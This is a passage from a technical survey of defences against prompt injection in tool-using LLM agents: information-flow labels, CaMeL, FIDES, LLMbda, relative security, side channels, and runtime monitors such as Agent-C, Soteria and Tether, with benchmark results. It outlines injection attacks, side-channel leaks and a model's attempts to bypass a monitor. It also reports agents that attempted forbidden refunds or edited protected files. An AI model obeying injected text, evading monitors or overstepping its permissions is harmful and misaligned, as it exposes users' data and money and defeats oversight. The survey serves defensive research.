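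Judging by the paper's descriptions, nine of the attacks could expose private data, and the other two ran an attacker's commands. For example, a malicious page led ChatGPT Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, to copy personal details to a page the attacker controlled from a site where the user was signed in. A browsing agent needs to navigate, copy and paste, so it would be hard to prevent this by removing tools, but a rule about where the personal details may go would have applied directly.

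The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because nearly any successful prompt injection counts as an information-flow failure, since untrusted text influences an action it should not. Every attack in the table also involves at least one other failure, so information-flow control was not the only possible remedy.

### One email affects the whole session

The trust rule also blocks the good trace. When the model calls the tool to send the summary to the manager, the context already contains today's mail, so the call is labeled ({user, manager}, untrusted). The label allows the manager to read the summary, but the rule blocks the call because it is untrusted. For the rest of the session, the assistant also can't book a meeting or pay an invoice, even if the user types out the request in full, because the mail is still in the context.

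A language model mixes everything in its context, and nobody has a reliable way to tell which inputs shaped an output, so the software has to assume that all of them did. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this problem label explosion.

More precise tracking of influence could make labels much less restrictive. Researchers have proposed removing an input to see whether the agent's action changes, replacing yes-or-no labels with a measure of influence, and tracing influence through the model's internals. Another proposal is to identify the messages that influenced a response and regenerate it from those alone. But most of these methods estimate influence, and an attacker could write an email that makes the estimate wrong.

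Finer labels are a safer improvement. Software can label each message, message field, or website separately. But once the model reads an untrusted field, its next output is untrusted again.

### A planner that never reads the mail

The programmer Simon Willison proposed a different remedy, the dual-LLM pattern, which uses two models. A planner chooses the tool calls but never reads untrusted data. A reader processes untrusted data but cannot call tools. Ordinary software passes values between them. For the office assistant, it works like this:

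1. The planner reads the user's request and calls `read_mail`. The software stores the result under the name `mail` and gives the planner only the name.
2. The planner asks for a summary of `mail`. The software passes the text to the reader and stores its answer as `summary`.
3. The planner calls `send_mail` with the manager as recipient and `summary` as the body. The software fills in the text and sends the message.

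The stranger's email never enters the planner's context, so it can't add a call or change the recipient. The body of the outgoing email is still untrusted, so the policy has to check each part of the call separately. It must require the recipient and the decision to send to be trusted, but accept an untrusted body.

This separation is enough to stop many attacks. The banking section of AgentDojo, a benchmark also used for Progent and TACIT, has 144 pairs of a user task and an injected instruction. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) classifies 97 of them as attacks that need a tool call or file that a plan for the user's task would never include. For example, if someone asks for a list of recent transactions, the plan includes no call that moves money, whatever the transaction descriptions contain.

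In the other 47 pairs, the plan already includes the calls that the attacker needs. The reader can also cause leaks without calling a tool. Suppose the assistant gives the reader the stranger's email and the user's private notes and asks for a reply. The email might lead the reader to quote the notes in its answer, which the plan would then send. Preventing this requires labels as well as the separation.

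### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, combines the two ideas. It handles a request in four steps.

First, the planner writes a whole program from the user's request, before any untrusted data arrives. For the office assistant, the program might be:

```
mail = read_mail(today)
summary = ask_reader("Summarise these messages", mail)
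send_mail(to=manager, body=summary)
```

CaMeL's own interpreter then runs this program, attaching labels to every value and combining the labels whenever the program combines values. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' labels against the tool's policy and refuses the call if the policy forbids it. In the example, `manager` comes from the user's request and is trusted, while `summary` has the label of the mail. If the program had taken the recipient from the mail, the interpreter could refuse to run the last line.

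Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, without attacks. With its policy checks off, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs using GPT-5.2 and 34 of 48 using MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, it completed 18 of 48 using either model.

Under attack, five injections succeeded in 622 completed runs with the checks off, and none in 588 with them on. These counts exclude some attacked runs that failed to complete. The planner–reader separation alone therefore stopped more than 99 per cent of the attacks in completed runs, and the checks stopped the rest but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. The checks may still be worth having, because AgentDojo's attacks predate CaMeL, and someone who studied the design could target the cases the separation leaves open.

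Both versions of CaMeL are defended agents. For comparison, Costa and colleagues' undefended agent, which used the older model GPT-4o, completed 98.8 per cent of banking tasks, though in a different set-up. CaMeL's checks also reduce task success more in some domains than in others. Garby and colleagues cite a result in which CaMeL completed 7 of AgentDojo's 21 tasks for the chat service Slack, far below its success rate on office tasks in Odersky and colleagues' comparison with TACIT.

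Most of the tasks that CaMeL cannot complete need an untrusted source to determine an important argument or the next step. For example, if a user asks the agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50, the account number is untrusted, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient blocks the payment. In two of the five successful attacks, the task was to follow the instructions in a file. The planner wrote a program that could carry out any instructions in the file, so with the checks off, the attacker's text again determined the tool calls.

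CaMeL has no proof that its interpreter tracks information correctly, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in the tracking. If a program sends an email only when the user's secret balance exceeds a threshold, CaMeL can block the email because the balance determined whether it would be sent. But CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. If a secret determines whether that change happens, an unchanged variable also reveals something about the secret, yet it keeps its public label.

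The other main gap is the loop outside the interpreter that gets a new program from the planner when one fails, because this loop doesn't track labels. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts could reveal the secret bit by bit. CaMeL censors the error messages to reduce this risk, but that gives no formal guarantee. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into text could make it trusted.

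### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, which keeps the ordinary agent loop. The planner chooses one tool call at a time, so it can respond to trusted results as they arrive.

When a tool returns data, FIDES compares each part's label with that of the context. It shows the planner any part that would leave the context's label unchanged and stores the rest in named variables. For example, if a mail server verifies sender addresses, the planner can see the addresses but not the subjects and bodies. The planner can use a variable as an argument, have an isolated reader process it, or inspect its contents. Inspecting the contents gives the context the variable's label, which may cause the policy to block later calls.

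The planner can also limit how much information it receives from untrusted data. For example, a user may want the assistant to book a meeting only if the sender of an email asks for one. The planner needs only a yes-or-no answer, so it has the reader return a Boolean value, and software prevents the reader from producing anything else. The sender can influence that value but can't use it to pass instructions to the planner. FIDES records the type of answer in the label, so a policy can accept an untrusted Boolean where it would reject untrusted text. A second query extracts the meeting details, which go to the calendar tool without passing through the planner.

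For secrecy, FIDES can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let g be the combined effect on stored data of the steps an agent took, and write d₁ ≈ d₂ if two sets of stored data agree on everything public. Explicit secrecy requires that, for every d₁ and d₂ on which those steps could be run,

> if d₁ ≈ d₂, then g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)

This property means that the steps must not copy secrets into public places. The comparison keeps the steps fixed, so the property doesn't cover what an observer could learn from the agent's choice of steps. For example, if the assistant messages the manager only when the payroll file contains a pay rise, even an empty message reveals the rise. Costa and colleagues argue that full noninterference would be too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid public actions after any access to secrets. Their policies can also include safety properties in Schneider's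 sense, such as rules on the order of calls.

FIDES was tested on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks. The table gives the percentage of user tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Plain agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
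| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The plain agent's average success rate across the four sections falls from 84 to 42 per cent when the checks are on. FIDES with checks reaches 50 per cent, so hiding data recovers only a small part of the loss. Much of the remaining loss arose because GPT-4o often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's stronger o1 model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of travel tasks instead of 41, and its average lead over the plain agent with checks doubled from 8 to 16 points. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably handle the variables better.

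Better models won't let FIDES complete every task. More than 40 per cent of the banking and Slack tasks depend on data that the planner hasn't seen, compared with 5 per cent of the office tasks. When a banking task requires the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example, FIDES is supposed to refuse.

Costa and colleagues counted no successful attacks with the checks on, after excluding results that AgentDojo had misjudged or that their policy permitted. With the checks off, 152 attacks succeeded against the plain agent and 21 against FIDES. A defence that asks the model to discard unneeded tools at the start let 20 attacks succeed.

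The zero partly reflects how Costa and colleagues chose the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's injection tasks targeted it, so the labels were bound to cover the benchmark's attacks. A real company would have to label its data before knowing where an attack would come from.

### A noninterference theorem for agents

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. An LLMbda program can send text to a model, receive a reply, run code that the model writes, and clear a conversation. It can also work in a temporary copy of a conversation and then return to the original. Every value and every conversation carries a label. Developers can therefore write the planner–reader separation in LLMbda instead of relying on a fixed part of the system.

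The main theorem is a form of probabilistic noninterference. It compares two starting states that look the same to an observer who may see only data with certain labels. Because a model may reply differently each time it runs, the theorem compares the probabilities of the visible results rather than single results.

The theorem is also "termination-insensitive", meaning that hidden data may influence whether a run finishes. Let μ₁(q) and μ₂(q) be the probabilities that the two starting states lead to a finished run with visible result q. A run that a policy check stops counts as unfinished, so these probabilities may add up to less than 1. The theorem guarantees that there is some ω with

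> μ₁(q) ≤ ω(q) and μ₂(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q, and Σ ω(q) ≤ 1

For example, suppose the observer can see only who the assistant writes to. With one version of the stranger's email, the assistant writes to the manager with probability 0.6 and to a colleague with probability 0.3, and otherwise doesn't finish. With another version, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4. The smallest possible ω takes the larger value for each recipient, and 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so the theorem allows this difference. If the assistant always wrote to the manager with the first version and always to the colleague with the second, the sum would be 2, which the theorem rules out.

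If every run finishes, the two sets of probabilities must be equal. Otherwise, half the sum of their absolute differences can be at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. A system can therefore leak more if it often stops before finishing or lets an attacker try repeatedly.

The theorem covers every program in the language, including programs that generate and run code, and assumes nothing about what a model's reply may contain. Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, which verifies each step of a mathematical argument. They also proved that the interpreter's results follow the probabilities in the language's mathematical definition, if each model reply is an independent draw from a distribution that depends only on the conversation. They verified the same interpreter that runs the agents, but not the code that contacts the model over the network.

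The proof also doesn't cover real tools. In the mathematical model, all data sources are part of the program, and the test agent used a simulated bank written in LLMbda. Anyone who connects LLMbda to a real mail server has to label incoming data correctly and place a check on every sensitive tool.

The test agent, Randori, runs its program on invented data until it works, and only then uses the real data. Failed attempts therefore don't expose the planner to untrusted data, which avoids the problem with CaMeL's retry loop. On the same banking tasks, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 31 of 48 with MiMo-v2.5. Garby and colleagues present this as about double CaMeL's success rate with checks on. However, Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and its planner may mark untrusted data as trusted. There were also only 16 distinct tasks, so the confidence intervals extend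 about 19 to 27 percentage points on either side.

### Security relative to a reference agent

Noninterference forbids some disclosures that people want. For example, a calendar assistant can't tell outsiders when its user is free without revealing something about the calendar. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) therefore compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text.

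A leak is a pair of secrets that an attacker can tell apart by supplying some input. Leaving out some technical conditions, an agent is relatively secure if

> leaks(agent) ⊆ leaks(reference agent)

Suppose the plan sends the calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injected instruction to send the calendar gives the attacker nothing that a genuine request wouldn't, so it is allowed under the definition. If an injection makes the agent also send a password-reset code, the agent fails the definition, because no email would make the reference agent reveal that code.

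The main theorem concerns a monitor that permanently revokes every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent reads anything untrusted. Dongol proves that this makes any plan relatively secure against an attacker who sees the content and order of the agent's messages. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single call, that the attacker cannot see refused calls, and that secrets and the monitor's responses don't affect when the model obeys an injection. For agents that never stop, it also assumes that the model eventually stops obeying injections.

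When an agent gives up a tool matters, because an injection can influence the agent at any moment after the agent reads it. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then gives up its sending tool. An injection in the email can make the agent send the secret before it gives up the tool. Giving up the tool just before reading the secret isn't enough either, because the agent may already hold private data from earlier work.

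For the office assistant, this monitor would have to revoke `send_mail` as soon as the assistant reads the mail, so the manager would never receive the summary. This doesn't violate relative security, because the reference agent has the same monitor and loses the tool too. For the same reason, even a monitor that refuses everything satisfies relative security. The agent can safely regain its tools in a new session if the model keeps nothing from the old one, so this kind of monitor suits an agent that handles separate requests better than one that must reply to what it reads.

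The definition can also be too permissive. Suppose the reference agent lets an attacker guess a PIN and replies only "right" or "wrong". The attacker can tell any two possible PINs apart by guessing one of them. An injection that reveals the whole PIN therefore doesn't let the attacker distinguish any new pairs of PINs, so the agent satisfies the definition, even though the attacker would otherwise have needed thousands of guesses. Dongol gives a stricter version that rejects this case.

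Dongol checked the definitions and proofs, about 31,600 lines in total, in Isabelle/HOL, another proof-checking system. Anthropic's Claude models helped write the proofs. Isabelle checks every proof regardless of who or what wrote it, but a person still has to check that the definitions express the intended meaning.

### Authorised exceptions

An information-flow system that allows no exceptions blocks many things people want to do. Declassification is an exception that permits a particular release of secret data, and endorsement is one that lets a program treat particular untrusted data as trusted.

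Some endorsements carry little risk. If the assistant sorts mail into eight categories and uses the category as the subject of its reply, a stranger can choose among eight subjects but can't write their own. This gives the stranger log₂ 8 = 3 bits of influence. But the number of bits doesn't measure the harm, since even one bit can do damage if it determines whether the assistant makes a payment.

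Broader endorsements give up more protection. In Garby and colleagues' experiment, the attack succeeded in 2 of Randori's 1,296 attacked runs, both in a task that told the agent to pay a bill described in a file. The attacker had replaced the file, and the planner had endorsed its contents. Without endorsement, no attack succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 75.0 to 62.5 per cent with one model and from 64.6 to 54.2 per cent with another. LLMbda at least makes each endorsement visible in the code, where a reviewer can find it. Garby and colleagues also prove that endorsing untrusted data never weakens the secrecy guarantee.

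A person can authorise an exception instead, but the approval should be specific. Dongol analyses a monitor in which an approval lets the agent send any one message. An injection can use up that approval to send private data, and the monitor then blocks the reply that the user approved. If the approval covers the exact text and recipient, the agent can send only that message.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that authenticated sources could justify some exceptions, for example when a known company has signed the documentation an agent needs to follow. The policy still has to state what the document may influence, because a signature proves who wrote it but doesn't make it safe to obey.

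### Side channels

Labels on the contents of messages don't track information that an agent reveals through its choice of which message to send. In another of Dongol's examples, the program asks the reader a question and sends an outsider either a 0 or a 1, depending on the answer. Both numbers are public constants, so the message passes label checks. But if an injection makes the answer depend on the user's private notes, the outsider learns one bit of information about them. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to prevent this leak by also labeling values with the conditions that led to them.

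An outsider may also learn something from the timing or number of messages, or from whether the monitor refuses a call. Suppose a prompt injection makes the agent request an approved web page if a secret bit is 0 and a forbidden page if it is 1. The monitor correctly allows the first request and blocks the second, but whoever runs the approved site learns the bit from whether a request arrives. An error message that shows the refused request could reveal much more.

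Developers can hide refusals from outsiders and limit how often an agent may retry. They can also stop secrets from determining which calls a program makes, though this rules out some ordinary requests, such as "tell the supplier if we're over budget".

Most of these channels carry little data compared with a call that emails the whole payroll file. For many companies, it would be reasonable to block direct copies and accept a small leak through the agent's choices, unless the secret is short, such as a PIN, and an attacker can repeat the attempt.

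### The right plan with the wrong content

Like access rules, labels can't stop the stranger's email from distorting the summary, because the calls, the recipient and every label are still correct.

The policy could also require a trusted message body. That would stop the tampering, but it would also stop the assistant from sending any summary of outside mail, since a useful summary depends on what outsiders wrote. The manager can learn from the label that outside mail influenced the text, but not whether the text is accurate.

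The harm is greater when the content controls money. According to Garby and colleagues, the CaMeL paper's own evaluation counted two injections as successful. In one, the agent made another payment by following a document's instructions, a case the paper places outside its threat model. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews, and AgentDojo's automatic check mistook the quotation for a successful attack.

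If the user asks the assistant to pay a bill, the bill is supposed to determine the amount and the account, so someone who can replace the bill can change both without changing the plan. Taking the account number from the company's supplier list and only the amount from the bill would keep the money out of a stranger's account, but the assistant could still overpay a real supplier.

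## Monitors that check sequences of actions, and proofs about them

The monitor needs a record of earlier payments to stop the assistant from overpaying a real supplier. If the same bill arrives twice, the second payment request can be identical to the first, with the correct account and amount, so a rule that examines one call at a time has to allow both or block both.

Many ordinary office rules depend on history in this way. For example, an agent must verify a customer's identity before reading out their order, and must have approval before deleting something. A monitor can enforce such rules, within the limits Schneider proved, if it records the relevant part of the trace.

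### A security automaton for the payroll rule

Suppose no message may leave the company after the assistant has read the payroll file. This rule is a narrower version of Schneider's rule against sending after reading a file, and it needs the same kind of two-state monitor, called a security automaton.

Once the assistant has read the payroll file, the automaton rejects mail to outside addresses but still allows everything else. On the bad trace, it works as follows:

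| Step | Call | State before | Verdict | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_mail(today)` | Payroll unread | Allow | Payroll unread |
| 2 | `read_file(payroll)` | Payroll unread | Allow | Payroll read |
| 3 | `send_mail(to: stranger)` | Payroll read | Reject | Payroll read |
| 4 | `send_mail(to: manager)` | Payroll read | Allow | Payroll read |

This version rejects the third call and lets the agent continue, so the manager still gets the summary. In a session that never accesses the payroll file, the assistant can write to customers as usual, which the directory rule would forbid.

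A monitor can enforce even this simple rule incorrectly. It must leave the "payroll unread" state before the read runs, because a model may request a read and a message in the same turn. If `save_note` can carry salaries into a later session, the monitor must also keep its state between sessions. Because the monitor never returns to "payroll unread", an assistant that has read payroll can't send a customer a price list later in the same session.

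Two states are enough because the rule is about one file. Suppose instead that an agent may read out an order only after that order's owner has identified themselves. With n orders, an automaton would need up to 2ⁿ states to record which owners have done so. Designers of agent monitors therefore often store the trace and write rules in first-order logic, which can express conditions such as "for every order" and "there is an earlier call".

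### Checking a call while the model writes it

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a monitor for rules about the order of calls. They tested it on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, where a retail agent must confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. For order details, the main part of the rule is:

> for every call `get_order_details(o)`, there is an earlier call f to `find_user_id_by_email` with output(f) = owner(o)

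The tool's developer supplies a read-only function that returns the owner's identity, so the monitor can check facts that don't appear in the trace.

With an open-weight model, Agent-C can intervene while the model is still producing the call. Agent-C generates the function's name and then the arguments one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, it regenerates only that argument. Once the call is complete, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses a solver to check whether the extended trace is consistent with the rules. If the solver finds that it isn't, or the check is inconclusive, Agent-C discards the call and samples a new one.

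Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this method needs, so with their models Agent-C waits for the whole call, checks it, and prompts the model again if the call fails the check. In both versions, if the retries run out, the model gets an error message in its context and the forbidden call never runs.

Agent-C raised the share of runs that followed the rules to 100 per cent, from 77.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7 per cent for GPT-5. Open-weight models averaged 37.8 per cent without a guardrail, 73.8 per cent with a judge model called DynaGuard, 82.3 per cent with a rule-based monitor called AgentSpec, and 100 per cent with Agent-C.

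The scores are perfect because the monitor enforces the same rules that define the measure. The change in task success is more informative. Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent and GPT-5's from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. But Kamath and colleagues count a task as successful only if the agent also followed the policy, so part of the gain may come from removing violations.

Checking during generation saves tokens but doesn't strengthen the guarantee, because a monitor at the action boundary with the same rules would block the same calls.

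In one test, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account instead of the card used for the purchase. Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though its prompt forbade it, but Agent-C blocked it. The shop's policy also permits refunds to a gift card the customer already has. The formal version of this policy is looser because it accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its identifier.

Agent-C's language can also express duties, such as closing a file after opening it. If any duties are outstanding when the model tries to finish, Agent-C ends the session with an error.

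### Verifying a plan before any tool runs

A monitor that blocks a tool call may leave a task half done. For example, an airline agent might cancel a booking and then be blocked from issuing the refund. Soteria (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid this by verifying a plan before the agent calls any tool.

Soteria relies on two kinds of specification. A tool contract states what must be true before a call and what will be true after it. A policy specification is a first-order formula over the whole trace. One airline rule requires the agent to check that no flight in a reservation has already taken place before cancelling it:

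> ∀ c ∈ Cancel, ∃ c′ ∈ NoFlown: c′ ≺ c and c′.reservation = c.reservation and c′.result = true

Here c′ ≺ c means c′ comes earlier in the trace than c. Other formulas track where a value came from, for instance to require that a refund amount comes from an earlier lookup of the same reservation.

A language model writes the plan as a set of states. Each state can make a tool call, and conditions called guards determine which state comes next. Soteria then computes a formula Σ(s) for each state s, describing every combination of values the plan's variables could have there. Dafny, an automated program verifier, tries to prove three things:

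- Every call meets its tool's precondition P. If guard g leads to the call, this means Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P.
- The plan never gets stuck. Σ(s) must be satisfiable, so that the state is reachable, and some guard must always hold, so Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ.
- Every path to a final state satisfies every policy specification.

Suppose a plan looks up a reservation, calculates the hours since booking, cancels if the answer is 24 or less, and otherwise declines. It can't get stuck, because the two branches cover every possible answer. But no path checks whether a flight has already taken place, so Dafny can't prove the airline rule. Soteria then sends a description of the failure to the planner, which tries again, up to eight times.

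If no plan passes every check, Soteria uses the best partly verified one. The model carrying out the plan may also depart from it. A runtime monitor therefore checks each proposed call against the contracts and policies. If the monitor blocks a call, the plan shows the model what it can do instead. After a call, the monitor compares the result with the tool's contract. If they disagree, the verification relied on a wrong description of the tool, so the monitor aborts the run, although the tool has already acted by then.

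He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models. No Soteria run violated a specification, and no other method avoided violations in more than 93 per cent of tasks on any benchmark. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88.0 per cent of airline tasks and 90.4 per cent of retail tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0 and 46.5 per cent for the best alternative.

Results were weaker on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long procedures. With no guardrail, Opus completed 30.2 per cent of the tasks, but only 11.6 per cent without breaking a rule. With Soteria, it completed 18.6 per cent. Enforcing the rules let the agent complete more tasks within them, but it also prevented the agent from completing some tasks that it had completed by breaking the rules.

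He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without a violation, followed by the total number of violations.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44, with 13 violations | 32, with 27 violations |
| Verified plan | 46, with 10 violations | 32, with 24 violations |
| Verified plan with reusable sub-plans | 50, with 12 violations | 38, with 22 violations |
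| The same with the runtime monitor | 60, with 0 violations | 62, with 0 violations |

Verifying the plan did little on its own, because the model could still depart from it. The monitor eliminated the violations and brought the largest gain in success. The experiment didn't test the monitor without a plan, so it doesn't show how much of that gain depends on a verified plan to return to.

Each sub-plan covers one standard procedure, such as a refund. Soteria verifies it once and then treats it like a tool with its own contract. Sub-plans mainly made verification easier, and 65 of 68 plans passed with them, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

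Planning also costs money. With Opus, an airline task cost about $0.80, up from $0.32 without a guardrail, because the agent replanned at every turn. On Toolathlon, where one plan per task was enough, Soteria was cheaper. People also had to check the formal rules, which took a few hours per benchmark. The researchers corrected some of those rules while auditing the results, so the zero violations were measured against rules they had improved on the same tasks.

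### Commands with undeclared effects

Agent-C and Soteria need the name and arguments of each call to show what the call does. A call to `run_code` doesn't show this, and neither does a shell command that starts a script. The monitor would have to predict what the code will do, which is impossible in general by Rice's theorem, or run it and observe the effects, when it may be too late to prevent them.

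Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, found a way to observe the effects before most of them become permanent. Their monitor, Tether, developed mainly at Google DeepMind, handles each command in four steps:

1. It runs the command in a disposable layer on top of the file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes go into the layer.
2. It records the command's system calls. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
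3. It translates the system calls and requests into eleven kinds of abstract action, such as `read`, `copy` and `uploadNet`.
4. It checks these actions against the policy. If the policy allows them, Tether forwards the requests and copies the changes to the real file system. Otherwise it drops the held requests and discards the layer.

Tether has to forward a request before the command can use the reply, so it checks each request against the actions observed up to that point. If a later action in the same command breaks the policy, Tether can discard the file changes but can't recall a request it has already forwarded.

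The only record Tether keeps of the past is the agent's privilege level, a label for the agent's context, and a label for every file and network address. The labels form a lattice of the kind Denning described. Sistla and colleagues illustrate the labels with three commands. In their example, `servers.csv` contains a company's inventory and is labeled Sensitive, and `report.txt` contains a harmless status report and is labeled Public. The policy allows only Public files to be uploaded to an outside site.

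| Command | Inferred action | Label of `report.txt` before | Verdict | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | `uploadNet(report.txt, site)` | Public | Allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | `copy(servers.csv, report.txt)` | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report again | `uploadNet(report.txt, site)` | Sensitive | Deny | Sensitive |

The first and third commands are identical, character for character. The verdict changes because the copy gave the report the inventory's label. If σ(f) is the label of file f, the update is

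> σ(`report.txt`) := σ(`servers.csv`) = Sensitive

(The full rule also joins in the destination folder's label, which is Public here.) If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then to the report, both copies carry the label. If it copies a public template to a different file and uploads that, Tether allows the upload.

Copied data is harder to track with a monitor that keeps only a log of events. Dogwood, an AWS language that adds rules about past events to Cedar, can forbid uploading a file that the agent copied from the inventory. A copy made through a temporary file needs a second rule, and a longer chain needs another. Covering m ways of copying and chains of up to k copies would take m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns, or 120 for three ways and chains of up to four copies. One broad rule could block uploads of every file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would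 also block the copy of the public template. Sistla and colleagues make this comparison to promote their own design, but the argument is sound for a language with no labels and no recursion.

System calls show only part of how data moves inside a program, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as influenced by the first. This causes some false alarms but avoids missing flows between the files it tracks.

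In the office assistant example, Tether would also work on the script that bypassed `read_file` and `send_mail`. If the script reads the payroll file and then tries to contact an outside server, the proxy holds the request. The monitor detects that the process has read a Sensitive file, and Tether drops the request.

### What Lean proves about Tether

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language and the monitor in Lean, the proof-checking system that Garby and colleagues used for LLMbda. The proofs are about the same definition that runs as the monitor, so they apply to its actual code rather than to a separate model of it. However, the proofs start from abstract actions, and Tether does much of its work before that point, so they don't cover that work.

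| Part | Basis |
|---|---|
| Adding permissive rules never overrides an existing denial. No rule can bypass a policy marked as required. The order of the rules doesn't matter. | Proof in Lean, for every policy |
| A rejected action leaves the monitor's labels and the agent's privileges unchanged. | Proof in Lean, for every policy |
| Seven properties hold for the policy used in the experiments. For example, if the agent's context contains no Secret data at the start, none ever enters it. | Proof in Lean, for traces of any length |
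| Tether infers the right abstract actions from system calls and network records. | Testing only |
| The operating-system kernel, call tracer, file layer, network proxy, and Lean's compiler and runtime work correctly. | Assumption |
| The initial labels and the lists of protected files and approved hosts are right. | Assumption |

The seven properties also cover privilege escalation, protected system files, and data sent to outside hosts. A language model wrote candidate proofs, which Lean then checked. These proofs cover whole traces, while the analysis tools for Cedar reason about one request at a time.

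The inference from system calls is the weak point. If Tether misses a single copy, the report keeps its Public label and the monitor allows the upload, even though every theorem in the table is still true.

Sistla and colleagues tested the inference by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs. Their generator creates a chain of file operations whose flows are known in advance, then writes a script that carries out the operations through randomly chosen mechanisms, such as pipes, links or direct transfers inside the kernel. If Tether's verdict or final labels differ from the expected ones, the inference has a bug.

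They also had Gemini 3.8 Flash try to bypass the monitor on ten tasks. Its success rate fell from 40 per cent to zero over three versions of the monitor as they fixed gaps, such as missing support for hard links, which give one file a second name. Another model removed any action outside Tether's scope before the monitor checked it, so the final result doesn't cover routes that Tether doesn't track.

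### Results for Tether and the runs it left out

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks in which coding agents do ordinary work, sometimes with a harmful side task. They used 199 adversarial and 218 benign runs from MonitoringBenchHonest, and 145 adversarial and 1,372 benign runs from LinuxArena. For comparison, they tested the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode, using Claude Sonnet 5, with its default rules and again with Tether's policy in its instructions.

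| Monitor | Attacks blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | Attacks blocked, LinuxArena | Benign runs blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | Benign runs blocked, LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 145 of 145 | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| Auto mode, default rules | 173 of 199 | 142 of 145 | 35.3% | 5.7% |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 164 of 199 | 143 of 145 | 14.7% | 1.7% |

When its instructions included the policy, the classifier raised fewer false alarms overall than Tether (3.5 against 4.7 per cent) but missed 37 attacks. Neither version of the classifier caught attacks hidden inside scripts.

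Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from the agent editing protected files when the task hadn't called for it, and 7 from contact with undeclared hosts. A stricter reader might count some of these 57 alarms as correct. The other 17 came from commands that opened secret files unnecessarily, for example by searching every file on the machine. Tether then treated the agent as having read the secrets and blocked later actions.

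The comparison covers only runs in which every action ran in the foreground and had effects that Tether can trace and model. Sistla and colleagues report the rest as percentages without raw counts, and the total they used isn't entirely clear. They report that 28.2 per cent of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1 per cent of LinuxArena runs require a judgement about content that no rule about files and network flows can make, such as whether a change to a permitted code file is malicious. Another 36.3 and 71.5 per cent, respectively, involve background processes or databases, whose effects Tether doesn't yet model. They also left out runs that they couldn't replay to the end or that needed outside services they couldn't imitate.

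Tether can block all background processes and database access so that an agent can't use them to escape the monitor. But much ordinary software work needs a database, and the false-alarm rates in the table don't cover this stricter policy.

The 100 per cent therefore applies to attacks that fit Tether's model. The policy also wasn't independent of the test, because Sistla and colleagues refined it with a language model and used benchmark runs to find rules that needed improvement. They did set the labels for each task without using information about the harmful side task. A new set of tasks would probably produce more false alarms until someone adjusted the policy again.

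### History the monitor can trust

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) asked whether recorded runs in existing benchmarks contain enough history to test this kind of rule. They replayed runs from AgentDojo and STAC, a set of 483 attacks built from tool calls that each look harmless on their own. They did not run any agents, so the results show when a rule would have raised an alarm but not how an agent would have responded.

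The study wrote its rules in metric first-order temporal logic, which can express conditions on earlier events, the data in them and the time between them. MonPoly, an existing monitor, checked the STAC runs against them. Five general rules required approval before an agent deleted something, switched off a protection, moved money, sent data out or operated a device.

These rules flagged 70.1 per cent of successful AgentDojo attacks and 71.8 per cent of STAC attacks, but also 29.3 per cent of AgentDojo's benign runs. MonPoly, VeriMon and a third monitor flagged the same 347 STAC attacks. VeriMon has a formally verified core, so this agreement makes it unlikely that bugs in the monitors caused the false alarms.

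On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4 per cent of successful attacks but also 79.2 per cent of benign runs, because the benchmarks rarely record approvals. None of 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains one, and only 6 of the 483 STAC attacks do. When no approval is recorded, a rule such as "no payment without approval" flags every payment.

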